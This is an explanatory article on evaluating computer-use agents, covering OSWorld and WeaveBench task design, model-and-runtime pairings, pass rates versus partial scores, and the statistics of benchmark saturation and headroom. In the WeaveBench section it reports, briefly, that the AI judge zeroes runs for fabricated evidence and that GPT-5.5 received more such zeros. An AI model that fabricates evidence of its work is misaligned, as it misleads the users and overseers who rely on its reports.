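# Benchmark saturation and headroom in the evaluation of computer-use agents, across pairings of model and runtime

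## How a computer-use benchmark works

A computer-use benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a real desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document or copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet. An agent is a trained AI model together with the software that lets it act on a computer. Researchers run an agent on every task, check each result with a program or another AI model, and report the share of tasks it completed. A benchmark is saturated when the leading agents all score so close to what a faultless agent would get that researchers can no longer use the scores to distinguish them. Headroom is the difference between the best score so far and the score a faultless agent would get.

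Agents can operate a computer through its graphical interface (GUI), using the screen, mouse and keyboard as most people do, or through its command-line interface (CLI), using typed commands and code. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced 369 tasks that involve both. Later benchmarks, including a successor, OSWorld 2.0, build on its design, so one of its tasks makes a good example.

### One task from start to finish

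Each OSWorld task is a short file that holds an instruction, setup commands and a recipe for grading. In one example from OSWorld's documentation, a user reading a web page in Chrome wants it saved to the desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and no margins.

Before the agent starts, OSWorld's software launches a virtual machine, a simulated computer running as a program on a real one, so the agent can do little damage outside it. The software restores the machine from a stored snapshot so that every agent begins from the same state. The setup commands then launch Chrome, open a connection through which outside programs can inspect the browser, and load the page, a blog post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng. Xie and colleagues start tasks in the middle of someone's work because people often want help when a program is already open or something has just gone wrong.

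The software then sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with a few lines of Python code that move the mouse or press keys. For example, "click(300, 540)" clicks at the point 300 pixels across and 540 down. The software runs the code inside the virtual machine and sends the model a new screenshot, the model picks its next action, and the cycle repeats. On the PDF task, a model that does well might press Ctrl+P to open the print window, choose "Save as PDF", set the margins to none, click Save, pick the desktop folder and confirm.

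A person would find this easy, but the agents of 2024 often didn't, partly because a model has to work out pixel positions from an image. Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them.

The loop stops when the model outputs DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches the step limit. FAIL is the right answer on 30 of the 369 tasks, where the user wants something the software can't do.

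The grader, a program written for the task, then checks what the agent left behind. For the PDF task, it fetches a file from one exact location on the virtual machine's desktop, makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares the two. An agent that did everything else correctly but saved the file in the Downloads folder would fail. Graders for other tasks might read the browser's stored data to check whether the agent deleted Amazon's cookies, or open a spreadsheet to check whether it filled in a table. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for the full set of tasks.

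OSWorld's graders check only this end state. The research group Epoch AI notes in its review of the benchmark that an agent is not penalized for reaching the target by an unexpected route. On the PDF task, it could produce the file with a typed command instead of using the print window. Xie and colleagues recorded an agent taking this approach when asked to remove the subtitles from a video and save them separately. The agent clicked at the top of the media player, then searched for and opened the terminal, the program in which users type commands. It typed one command to extract the subtitles and another to save a copy of the video without them, then declared the task done.

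Such routes are common enough to affect what the score means. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can complete tasks on a computer than that it can use a graphical interface well.

### Model and runtime

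That loop involves two pieces of software, the model and the runtime. The model is the trained AI system that reads the task and decides what to do next. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, provides tools, manages the model's input and executes its actions.

| Point in the loop | What the runtime does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Supplies standing instructions and a list of available tools | Interprets the user's request |
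| Observation | Takes the screenshot and selects how much earlier history to include | Finds the relevant buttons and text in the image |
| Decision | Passes this material to the model and waits for a reply | Chooses an action and writes it in the required format |
| Action | Reads the reply, carries out the click or command and records it | Nothing until the result comes back |
| End | Stops the run on the model's signal or at the step limit | Judges whether the task is finished or impossible |

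The virtual machine, the instruction and the grader belong to the benchmark.

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 114 long tasks that each require both GUI and CLI work, divides responsibilities between model and runtime similarly. It assigns reasoning, locating things in images, using context, formatting tool calls and following instructions to the model. It assigns the loop, tool wrappers, GUI access, file state and logging to the runtime.

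Runtimes differ a good deal. The one that Xie and colleagues used for their first experiments sent the model only the three most recent observations and actions. It let the model act only through the mouse and keyboard, so an agent that needed a terminal had to open one on the screen. The runtimes that people now use for daily work give the model direct tools for running commands and editing files. Common ones are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, the open-source OpenClaw, and Hermes Agent, which works with any model. These began as command-line products, so Li and colleagues had to add GUI control. They wrote one small plugin for all four, with a screenshot tool and nine basic actions such as click, drag and type.

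Many writers call the runtime a "harness" or a "scaffold", using the words interchangeably. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it", and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" the same way for Codex CLI. Some specialists distinguish the two terms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape what the model sees, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and handles its tool calls, but acknowledges that product makers use "harness" for everything except the model. "Runtime" covers both layers. An "evaluation harness" is the separate infrastructure that hands out a benchmark's tasks, records the runs and grades them.

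A computer-use benchmark scores a pairing, meaning one model in one runtime with stated settings. The model chooses what to click, and the runtime carries out the click, so neither can complete a task alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point, stating that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together". People often shorten the result to the model's name, which is convenient but omits the runtime and settings.

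### What counts as a pass

The main score on most benchmarks is the pass rate, the share of tasks a pairing completes in full by the benchmark's rule. Many also report a partial score, the average share of credit the pairing earns per task, including unfinished tasks.

An agent can earn high partial credit on a task it fails. Suppose an employee wants an expense claim filed from a receipt. The grader checks ten things at the end: the amount, the currency, the date, the merchant, the category, the cost centre, the employee number, the approver, the attached receipt, and whether the agent submitted the claim. An agent that fills in every field correctly and attaches the receipt but never presses Submit meets nine of the ten checks and earns 90% partial credit, even though it has failed the task because the employer has received no claim.

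In symbols, let s be the score on one task, between 0 and 1, and let τ be the score needed to pass:

- Pass rate = (number of tasks with s ≥ τ) ÷ (number of tasks)
- Partial score = (sum of s over all tasks) ÷ (number of tasks)

A pairing that made the same kind of slip on each of 100 tasks would have a partial score of 90%, but its pass rate would be zero if passing required full marks (τ = 1). Li and colleagues set τ at 0.8 for WeaveBench, so the same pairing would pass every task if their grader gave each run 0.9. Pass rates from two benchmarks aren't directly comparable unless their scoring rules match.

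Scoring in the original OSWorld is close to pass or fail, although its reward function can return a fraction for a partly achieved goal. That was reasonable for short tasks, but *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) argues for finer scoring on long ones, because pass-or-fail grading gives the same zero to an agent that makes no meaningful progress and to one that does most of the work but misses a last verification step. The new benchmark's 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. Its best pairing at release in June 2026 ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and passed 20.6% of tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. The partial score reflects improvement that the pass rate misses, but the pass rate is closer to what a user cares about, since someone still has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

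Every result also depends on a step budget, the most actions or model turns the tester allows per task. Xie and colleagues set it at 15, which they judged enough for most of their tasks. The budgets in *OSWorld 2.0* are 150, 300 and 500. A tight budget can understate a model's ability. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, reran many agents for *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), and OpenAI's o3 passed between 9.1% and 23.0% of tasks depending on the budget.

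Budgets don't always use the same unit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports WeaveBench runs with a limit of 25 rounds, where each round consists of managing, executing and auditing. That limit could allow much more work than a limit of 25 single clicks.

### What OSWorld contains

Nine computer science students built the OSWorld tasks in about 1,800 hours of work over more than three months. They drew on forums, tutorials, video tips and their own daily experience, and adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. Of the 369 tasks, 268 require one application and 101 require several. The applications are Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the media player VLC, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code, and the word processor, spreadsheet and slide programs of the LibreOffice suite.

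Many published OSWorld scores cover 361 of the benchmark's 369 tasks. The other eight need a Google Drive account, and network problems can break their setup. XLANG Lab's project page, *OSWorld*, allows testers to configure these eight by hand or leave them out.

All of the main tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. Few people use Linux on a desktop, but Xie and colleagues chose it mainly because licences restrict copying Windows and macOS into a public benchmark, and because open-source applications make it easier to set up a task and inspect the result. Epoch AI suspects the choice does little harm, since there is some evidence that skill on one operating system carries over to another.

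Most of the tasks are short. People who had not used the software before took a median of about 112 seconds. The median task in Epoch AI's review needs a minimum of six steps, where a step is a click, keystroke or text entry. A typical six-step task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. Only about 5% of tasks need more than 50 steps. One of these, at 104 steps, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. In practice, agents take more steps than the minimum. *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of about 30 steps per run on the original benchmark, though detours and a few long tasks probably both raise that average.

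Although these tasks are simple, they resemble everyday office work, which is the main reason people watch the scores. Epoch AI treats the benchmark as a measure of progress toward AI systems that could serve as digital coworkers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their agents on it, and XLANG Lab credits it with helping new startups emerge. The best score has also risen quickly, from 12.24% in the original paper to 83.5% on the revised tasks by June 2026.

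Scores on newer benchmarks start much lower. On WeaveBench, the best pairing, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2% of tasks in June 2026, and Li and colleagues concluded that their benchmark "remains far from saturated". They based this conclusion about the benchmark on the score of one model in one runtime.

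## Saturation: when scores stop telling systems apart

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are approaching the ceiling (the score a faultless agent would get) and chance could explain the differences between those scores. When only the second condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

People also use "saturated" more loosely, to mean that AI has reached human level on a benchmark or has mastered the task. A benchmark can be saturated in one sense but not the others.

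### Saturation, stagnation, human level and mastery

Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, and 16 of them have broken graders that reject every answer, so the highest possible score is 96%. People pass 72% of the tasks. The table gives hypothetical pass rates for the five best agents in each of four successive years.

| Year | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 35% | 27% | 20% | 12% | Agents well separated |
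| 2 | 46% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 44% | Stagnated |
| 3 | 84% | 76% | 68% | 60% | 52% | Leaders above human level, agents well separated |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 93% | Saturated |

With 400 tasks, a 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance at any score, and near 95% a gap of about 3 points is enough. In year 1 each agent is clearly better than the next. In year 2 the five agents are too close to tell which is best, although the ceiling is still 50 points away. Perhaps all five lack the same skill, or the scoring is too noisy to show real differences between them. In year 3 a new kind of system arrives and the benchmark becomes useful again. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this can happen to a stagnated benchmark, for example with the arrival of models trained to reason at length or to use tools.

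By then the two leading agents pass more tasks than people do, but the benchmark's scores still clearly separate all five agents. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition partly for this reason, and partly because human baselines are often missing or measured differently across benchmarks.

Year 4 meets both conditions for saturation, but the best agent still fails 4 of the 384 tasks that have working graders. At that rate, an office that gave it a hundred similar jobs a day would see about one failure a day, which might matter a great deal if the jobs were payments. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes the same pattern in fifteen real benchmarks that researchers had come to regard as saturated. Relabelling subsets of them showed that, on most of these benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from wrong or ambiguous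 answer keys. The rest included genuine mistakes, which had gone unnoticed because researchers assumed that the remaining errors were noise.

### How much of a score is chance

To say that two agents are "too close to separate", one needs an estimate of how far a score could move by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that its makers could have written. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the typical size of that movement, called the standard error, is:

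SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If an agent passes 45% of 400 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 40% to 50%. When two agents are compared, both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two agents near 45%, that is 3.5 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 7-point gap used above.

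Some of this luck comes from the choice of tasks and some from the computer-use agent, which may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business web applications, a Qwen model earned a partial score of 0.80 on its first run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice on the same task and then 0.70.

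Such swings only partly cancel out over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two runtimes, at two settings of the models' randomness, ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. A pairing's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the environments and the software that serves the models also introduce small differences. One pairing averaged 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. Miller's formula gives 1.9 points for that score, which is larger because it also accounts for chance in which tasks are in the benchmark. A 2-point improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance alone.

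The formula becomes unreliable on small benchmarks, especially near 0% and 100%. An agent that passes all of 20 tasks would have a standard error of zero, even though it could fail the next task. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known pass rates. With 100 tasks, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent. For an agent that passes 2 of 114 tasks, the ordinary formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.2%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 6.2%.

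### Why the level of the score matters

Two agents of fixed but unequal ability look further apart when they pass about half of a benchmark's tasks than when they pass nearly all of them. Statisticians often express ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the pass rate, because this scale has no upper or lower limit. A pass rate of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 90% is about 2.2, and 98% is about 3.9. Suppose every task is equally hard and one agent is better than the other by a small amount d on this scale.

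The first step is to turn d into a difference in pass rates. The slope of the curve that relates pass rate to log-odds is p(1 − p), so the two scores differ by about p(1 − p)d. The standard error of that difference, for two agents that both score near p, is √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n). Dividing one by the other gives the gap measured in standard errors:

separation ≈ d × √(n p(1 − p) ÷ 2)

As pass rates move away from 50%, the gap and the noise both shrink, but the gap shrinks faster. The table shows this for 400 tasks and d = 0.5, roughly the difference between passing 44% and 56% of tasks.

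| Typical pass rate | Gap in scores | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Tasks needed for the same separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 | 1× |
| 70% or 30% | 10.5 points | 3.2 points | 3.2 | 1.2× |
| 90% or 10% | 4.5 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 | 2.8× |
| 98% or 2% | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | 1.0 | 13× |

The last column follows from the formula, since the number of tasks needed is proportional to 1 ÷ p(1 − p). Discrimination falls slowly at first, so a benchmark on which the leaders pass 70% of tasks separates them nearly as well as one on which they pass half. At 98%, which leaders have reached on one test of office tasks, researchers would need about 13 times as many tasks as at 50% to detect the same difference in ability.

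The formula is symmetrical, so a benchmark that is far too hard separates agents as badly as one that is far too easy. This happens at the bottom of WeaveBench's leaderboard. In the runs where Li and colleagues used OpenClaw for every model, GPT-5.1-codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed two of the 114 tasks (1.8%), and a large Qwen model passed one (0.9%). The Qwen model had the highest partial score of the three, at 0.318 against 0.226 and 0.223, so even the order of these models depends on which score is used.

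One argument for very hard tests is that a single success can be convincing. If a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, nobody would complain that the sample size was one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) accepts this but notes that such a success is informative because it is unlikely, and that the usual result is a failure, which provides almost no information. Once a few agents occasionally succeed, small hard benchmarks have to meet the same statistical standards as any other.

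### When tasks differ in difficulty

Real tasks aren't equally hard. Adding page numbers to a document and reconciling a year of accounts would not have the same pass rate for any agent. If pᵢ is the chance that agents of roughly this ability pass task i, and run-to-run luck is the only noise considered, the formula becomes:

separation ≈ d × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ 2)

Each task contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so a task that the leading agents all pass or all fail contributes nothing. If the leaders always pass 40 of 100 tasks, never pass another 40, and pass the remaining 20 half the time, the benchmark separates them no better than those 20 tasks would alone, even though their average score is 50%, apparently the ideal level.

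For a given average score, a benchmark discriminates best between agents of similar ability when all its tasks are equally hard. At an average of 98%, discrimination is poor even in that best case, while at 50% it can be good, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

Data from Bjarnason and colleagues give an idea of how much real tasks vary in difficulty. One of their pairings passed 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would pass about 16% of the tasks every time, about 47% never, and about 37% only some of the time. In a comparison with a slightly better agent, most of the evidence would come from that last group.

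Tasks that are too hard today may still be worth keeping. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 security tasks, gave each agent four attempts at every task and used a statistical model to place agents' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. Some tasks were not solved by any agent in any attempt. On 66 tasks, including these, the strongest agent's estimated chance of success was below 50%. The hardest of these tasks do little to rank current agents, but they will help distinguish later agents as those agents start to solve them. A wide range of difficulty makes a benchmark somewhat less able to separate agents at any one time, but keeps it useful for longer.

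Researchers who want to save money instead concentrate on tasks of middling difficulty, which are the most informative. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a rule that keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes choosing tasks one at a time, each time picking the one expected to reveal most about the agent given its results so far. The method maximises pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) multiplied by a factor for how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones.

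Both methods require an estimate of how hard each task is, which is difficult to get. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a raw failure rate depends on which models tried the task, so it estimates difficulty and ability together for 25 benchmarks. The middle band can also be almost empty. In SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it contained only four tasks. Wang is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that when agents' results vary a lot between runs, a handful of tasks can't give a reliable signal, however carefully they are chosen.

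### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents usually attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, but the calculations so far have treated their scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. Taking the difference between the agents' scores on each task, then averaging those differences, removes much of the noise that comes from drawing an easy or hard set.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and A passes 50 while B passes 40. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the 10-point gap is 7.0 points, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors and could well be luck. If the task-by-task results show that only A passed 12 tasks, only B passed 2, and the agents agreed on the other 86, the standard error falls to 3.6 points. The same gap is then 2.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If the agents had disagreed more often, with 20 tasks passed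 only by A and 10 only by B, the standard error would be 5.4 points and the gap could still be luck.

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in noise because it needs no extra runs. Wang measured its size in practice by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The standard error of a task-by-task comparison was usually close to √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), the figure for a single score, which is about 30% smaller than the figure for two separate exams. The p(1 − p) term remains, so discrimination still peaks at 50% and the multiples of 2.8 and 13 don't change.

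Repeating the runs makes even smaller differences detectable. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and in Wang's example two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 points to pass the usual test of significance. Comparing the models task by task lowers that to 8 points, and averaging many attempts at each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the chance variation that comes from which problems were chosen.

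The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on the smallest difference its makers want to detect. In one of Miller's worked examples, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 tasks. The example has an error in the term for how much the two models' scores vary together, and correcting it lowers the number to about 727. Benchmarks the size of WeaveBench and OSWorld 2.0 can separate agents that are 15 or 20 points apart, but they can't detect small improvements unless users run every task many times, and perhaps not even then.

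### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use their definition to score saturation from 0 to 1, where higher means more saturated. The steps below calculate the score for WeaveBench from the five highest pass rates in the runs that gave every model the same runtime: 35.1%, 33.3%, 22.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%.

1. Take the best score and the fifth-best. Here s₁ = 0.351 and s₅ = 0.061, a gap of 0.290.
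2. Replace the number of tasks n with an "effective" size, n^0.5. For 114 tasks this is about 10.7.
3. Work out the standard error of the gap with that effective size: √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ 10.7), or about 0.163.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalised range, R. Here R = 0.290 ÷ 0.163, or about 1.77.
5. The index is exp(−R²), which comes to about 0.04.

If the five scores were identical, R would be 0 and the index would be 1. Akhtar and colleagues label index values below 0.01 "very low", those up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.7 "moderate", up to 0.9 "high", and above 0.9 "very high". WeaveBench falls in the low band, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that it is not saturated.

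A low index doesn't mean that WeaveBench can pick out the best model. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 40 tasks and GPT-5.5 second with 38. With all 114 tasks counted at full weight, the standard error of that gap is about 6.3 points, so the two models are about 0.3 standard errors apart. Wang's rule for task-by-task comparisons would raise this to about 0.4. The index is low because fifth place is far behind first, and it doesn't show which of the top two models is better.

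The calculation also leaves out the second half of the definition, nearness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues seldom know a benchmark's true ceiling, so they use the best score so far in its place. The leader is therefore always at the ceiling, and the index measures only how close the top scores are to one another. On the invented leaderboard above, the stagnated scores of year 2 get an index of 0.98 and the saturated scores of year 4 get 0.93. A real example is LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions on which the top five models all score around 79%. Its index is 0.99, yet Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation in the models, not a completed task.

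The choice of n^0.5 also needs some defence. The benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Taking the square root reduces this effect but discards most of the evidence in a small benchmark. WeaveBench's 114 tasks count as fewer than 11. The study also gives a yes-or-no test, which treats the top systems as statistically alike if R is below 1.96. WeaveBench's R is 1.77, so a model that passed 40 tasks and one that passed 7 would count as alike, even though they are nearly six standard errors apart when the standard error is calculated in the ordinary way.

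The saturation label depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0, which ignores the number of tasks, the same five WeaveBench scores give an index of 0.74, in the "high" band. With an exponent of 1, the index is practically zero. Across the benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, only 23.3% kept their label when the exponent changed from 0.5 to 0, and only 18.3% when it changed from 0.5 to 1. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how crowded benchmarks are at the top, but much weaker for judging whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

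Other researchers have proposed simpler measures, but these also have problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the normalised gap between the best model and the median model is below 0.05, which does not account for the number of tasks. *Benchmark^2* (2026) divides the spread of scores by their average, then adjusts for how many pairs of models differ by more than 2 points. Dividing by the average makes hard benchmarks look better at separating models, because the same spread in points counts for twice as much when the average score is half as high. The 2-point threshold is also small on WeaveBench, where it amounts to little more than two tasks.

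### What 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 language-model benchmarks. They started from 190 that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and kept those with clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks (29) had an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Because the saturation labels depend so heavily on the exponent, this result is best read as a rough sign that top scores are often close together.

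Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend alone was not statistically significant, though age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that considered many properties together. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their systems to any benchmark that stays fixed, but their data can't establish the cause. After allowing for age, they found that benchmarks with more citations were not reliably more saturated.

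The other consistent factor was size, with larger test sets having lower indices. Part of this result is built into the formula. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%, the index is 0.89 on a benchmark of 100 questions and 0.32 on one of 10,000. Larger tests do separate systems better, but this follows from the standard error and isn't a finding about the 60 benchmarks. The regression can't separate the effect built into the formula from any further effect of size.

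Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. This is their most surprising result, because many benchmark makers keep their test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which should delay saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison would miss anything but a very large effect. Their advice that makers should not rely on secrecy alone is sensible, but the data are too limited to show that secrecy doesn't help.

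Benchmarks written by experts appeared to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age. Multilingual benchmarks had lower saturation rates than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger, which probably explains most of the difference. Answer format made no detectable difference; multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as those with free-form answers.

Akhtar and colleagues restricted their study to text, so none of the 60 benchmarks tests an agent on a graphical desktop. The closest are SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, where agents write code or type commands. The scores also come from public leaderboards that run and grade models differently, which seriously complicates evaluating computer-use agents.

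## Headroom: what a best pass rate of 41.2% shows

A best pass rate of 41.2% leaves almost 59 points between the leading pairing and a perfect score on WeaveBench. Li and colleagues took this gap as evidence that the benchmark was far from saturated. Their conclusion needs several assumptions besides the score. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The best of the tested pairings passes 41.2% of the tasks.
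2. The grades are right.
3. Agents fail because of what they can't yet do, and not because of broken tasks or a faulty set-up.
4. The tested pairings come close to the best available.
5. Therefore the benchmark has room to separate better systems.

The real headroom is smaller than 59 points if the grader rejects good work or some tasks are impossible. If a much better pairing was already available in June 2026, just running it would have raised the best pass rate and reduced the headroom.

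### What the tasks require

The 114 tasks cover eight kinds of work: desktop settings, documents, games, web development, data analysis, server operations, 3D and engineering design, and graphic design. Each kind has 10 to 18 tasks. In one server workflow, an agent notices a spike in errors on a monitoring dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file, and checks the dashboard again to see whether the errors have stopped. Li and colleagues built the tasks from public material, and 91 of them link to a post in which a real user describes the problem.

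Every task in the benchmark had to require both GUI and CLI work in the same run. An expert's solution had to alternate between the two and involve several applications that affect one another. The resulting tasks are long. In the best-scoring run on each task, agents made a median of 76 tool calls and switched between the interfaces 16 times.

To check whether the tasks need both the command line and the screen, Li and colleagues listed 19 operations that they consider possible through only one of them, such as tracing a program's calls to the operating system (command line) or matching colours by eye (screen). Every task includes at least one operation of each kind. But 11 tasks include only the two operations that produce what the agent has to hand in, a structured data file and a screenshot as evidence. In these tasks an agent could perhaps do the real work through one interface and need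 the other only to document it.

An independent reviewer then checked each task, and Li and colleagues ran three pilot agents to find broken, ambiguous or trivial tasks, which they then revised. This step should have caught many faulty tasks. It also made the benchmark harder for the agents of the time, so a low score at release is partly by design.

### How a run becomes a pass

Li and colleagues grade the work with an AI agent they call the judge, GPT-5.5 running in OpenClaw. It can open the files the tested agent produced, look at images, and read the record of everything that agent did.

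For each required file, the judge breaks the requirements into three to eight statements it can check. For a screenshot of a monitoring page, the statements might be that the page is real, that it lists at least 100 items, and that the faulty item is marked in red. Each statement earns full credit if satisfied and half credit if partly satisfied. A file that misses a mandatory requirement can't score above 0.40.

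The judge also scores the whole run on eight dimensions, including whether the evidence is authentic, whether the agent followed its instructions, and how well it recovered from errors. If q is the average of those eight scores and d is the score for the correctness of the files, the final score is:

- s = 0, if the judge finds fabricated evidence
- s = the lower of q and d, otherwise

The agent passes if s is at least 0.8. Taking the lower score prevents an agent from making up for poor results with a tidy process.

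Under these rules, a single file that scores below 0.6 limits d to 0.7, which is enough to fail the task. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 solved a level of the puzzle game Sokoban in 42 moves, and its solution and statistics files earned full marks. The task also required three screenshots of the solved game, but the agent took them after the game window had closed, and two were identical. The run scored 0.70 and failed.

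The agent broke its instructions, but a user who only wanted the puzzle solved would have been satisfied. The leading pairing's partial score was 53.2%, 12 points above its pass rate.

### Ten models in one runtime

Li and colleagues first compared ten models in OpenClaw, using the reasoning setting that gave each model its best result.

| Model | Pass rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.1% | 48.2% |
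| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 18.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 6.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1-codex | 1.8% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.9% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Think | 0.9% | 9.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The benchmark clearly separates older from newer models. Across five generations of OpenAI models, the pass rate rises with each release, from 1.8% to 33.3%. Partial scores follow release order less closely. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 earned almost the same average credit, although GPT-5.5 passed 12 more tasks. One likely reason is that the judge gave GPT-5.5 more zeros for fabricated evidence, which offset part of its advantage.

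The reasoning setting affects the pass rate as much as moving from one model generation to the next. GPT-5.5 passed 10.5% of tasks on its low setting, 29.8% on medium and 33.3% on high. Someone who tested it only on low would have ranked it below GPT-5.3-codex and estimated much more headroom.

Li and colleagues report that, of the eight kinds of work, 3D design and graphic design were the two worst for every model with a meaningful pass rate, and conclude that the graphical interface is what holds agents back. Their results contradict that ranking, since graphic design was GPT-5.5's best category in OpenClaw, at 40.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on data analysis. There were only 10 graphic design tasks, so a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

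In a second round, Li and colleagues ran the two strongest models in three more runtimes. The best pass rate, 41.2%, came from Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

### Do the tasks really need both interfaces?

Low scores could mean that working across two interfaces is hard, or that the runtime limits the model. To find out, Li and colleagues tested four models in OpenClaw with both interfaces and with each one alone. The models passed between 18.4% and 35.1% of tasks with both interfaces, at most 1.8% with only the GUI tools, and at most 3.5% with only the CLI tools.

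This is weaker support for the claim that the tasks need both than it first appears, because Li and colleagues attribute the GUI-only collapse to screenshots, which filled the model's context window (the limited amount of material it can take in at once) before the task ended. That is partly a limit of the runtime, since a runtime can discard old screenshots, as the one in the first OSWorld experiments did. The GUI-only result therefore doesn't show how many tasks a model could complete by mouse and keyboard with better management of its history.

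The CLI-only result is also hard to interpret, because an agent with a terminal can often reach the graphical interface through it. When GPT-5.5 had both sets of tools, it took screenshots by typed command 2.2 times as often as with the screenshot tool that Li and colleagues had added. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later runtime whose only tool is a terminal. Its agent types commands to take screenshots, load them into the model's context and, where necessary, move the mouse. With GPT-5.5, the agent passed 53.5% of WeaveBench tasks, compared with 2.6% for the same model in the CLI-only test. The CLI-only agents may have lacked a way to view images, which would have made it hard to supply the screenshots that the tasks require as evidence.

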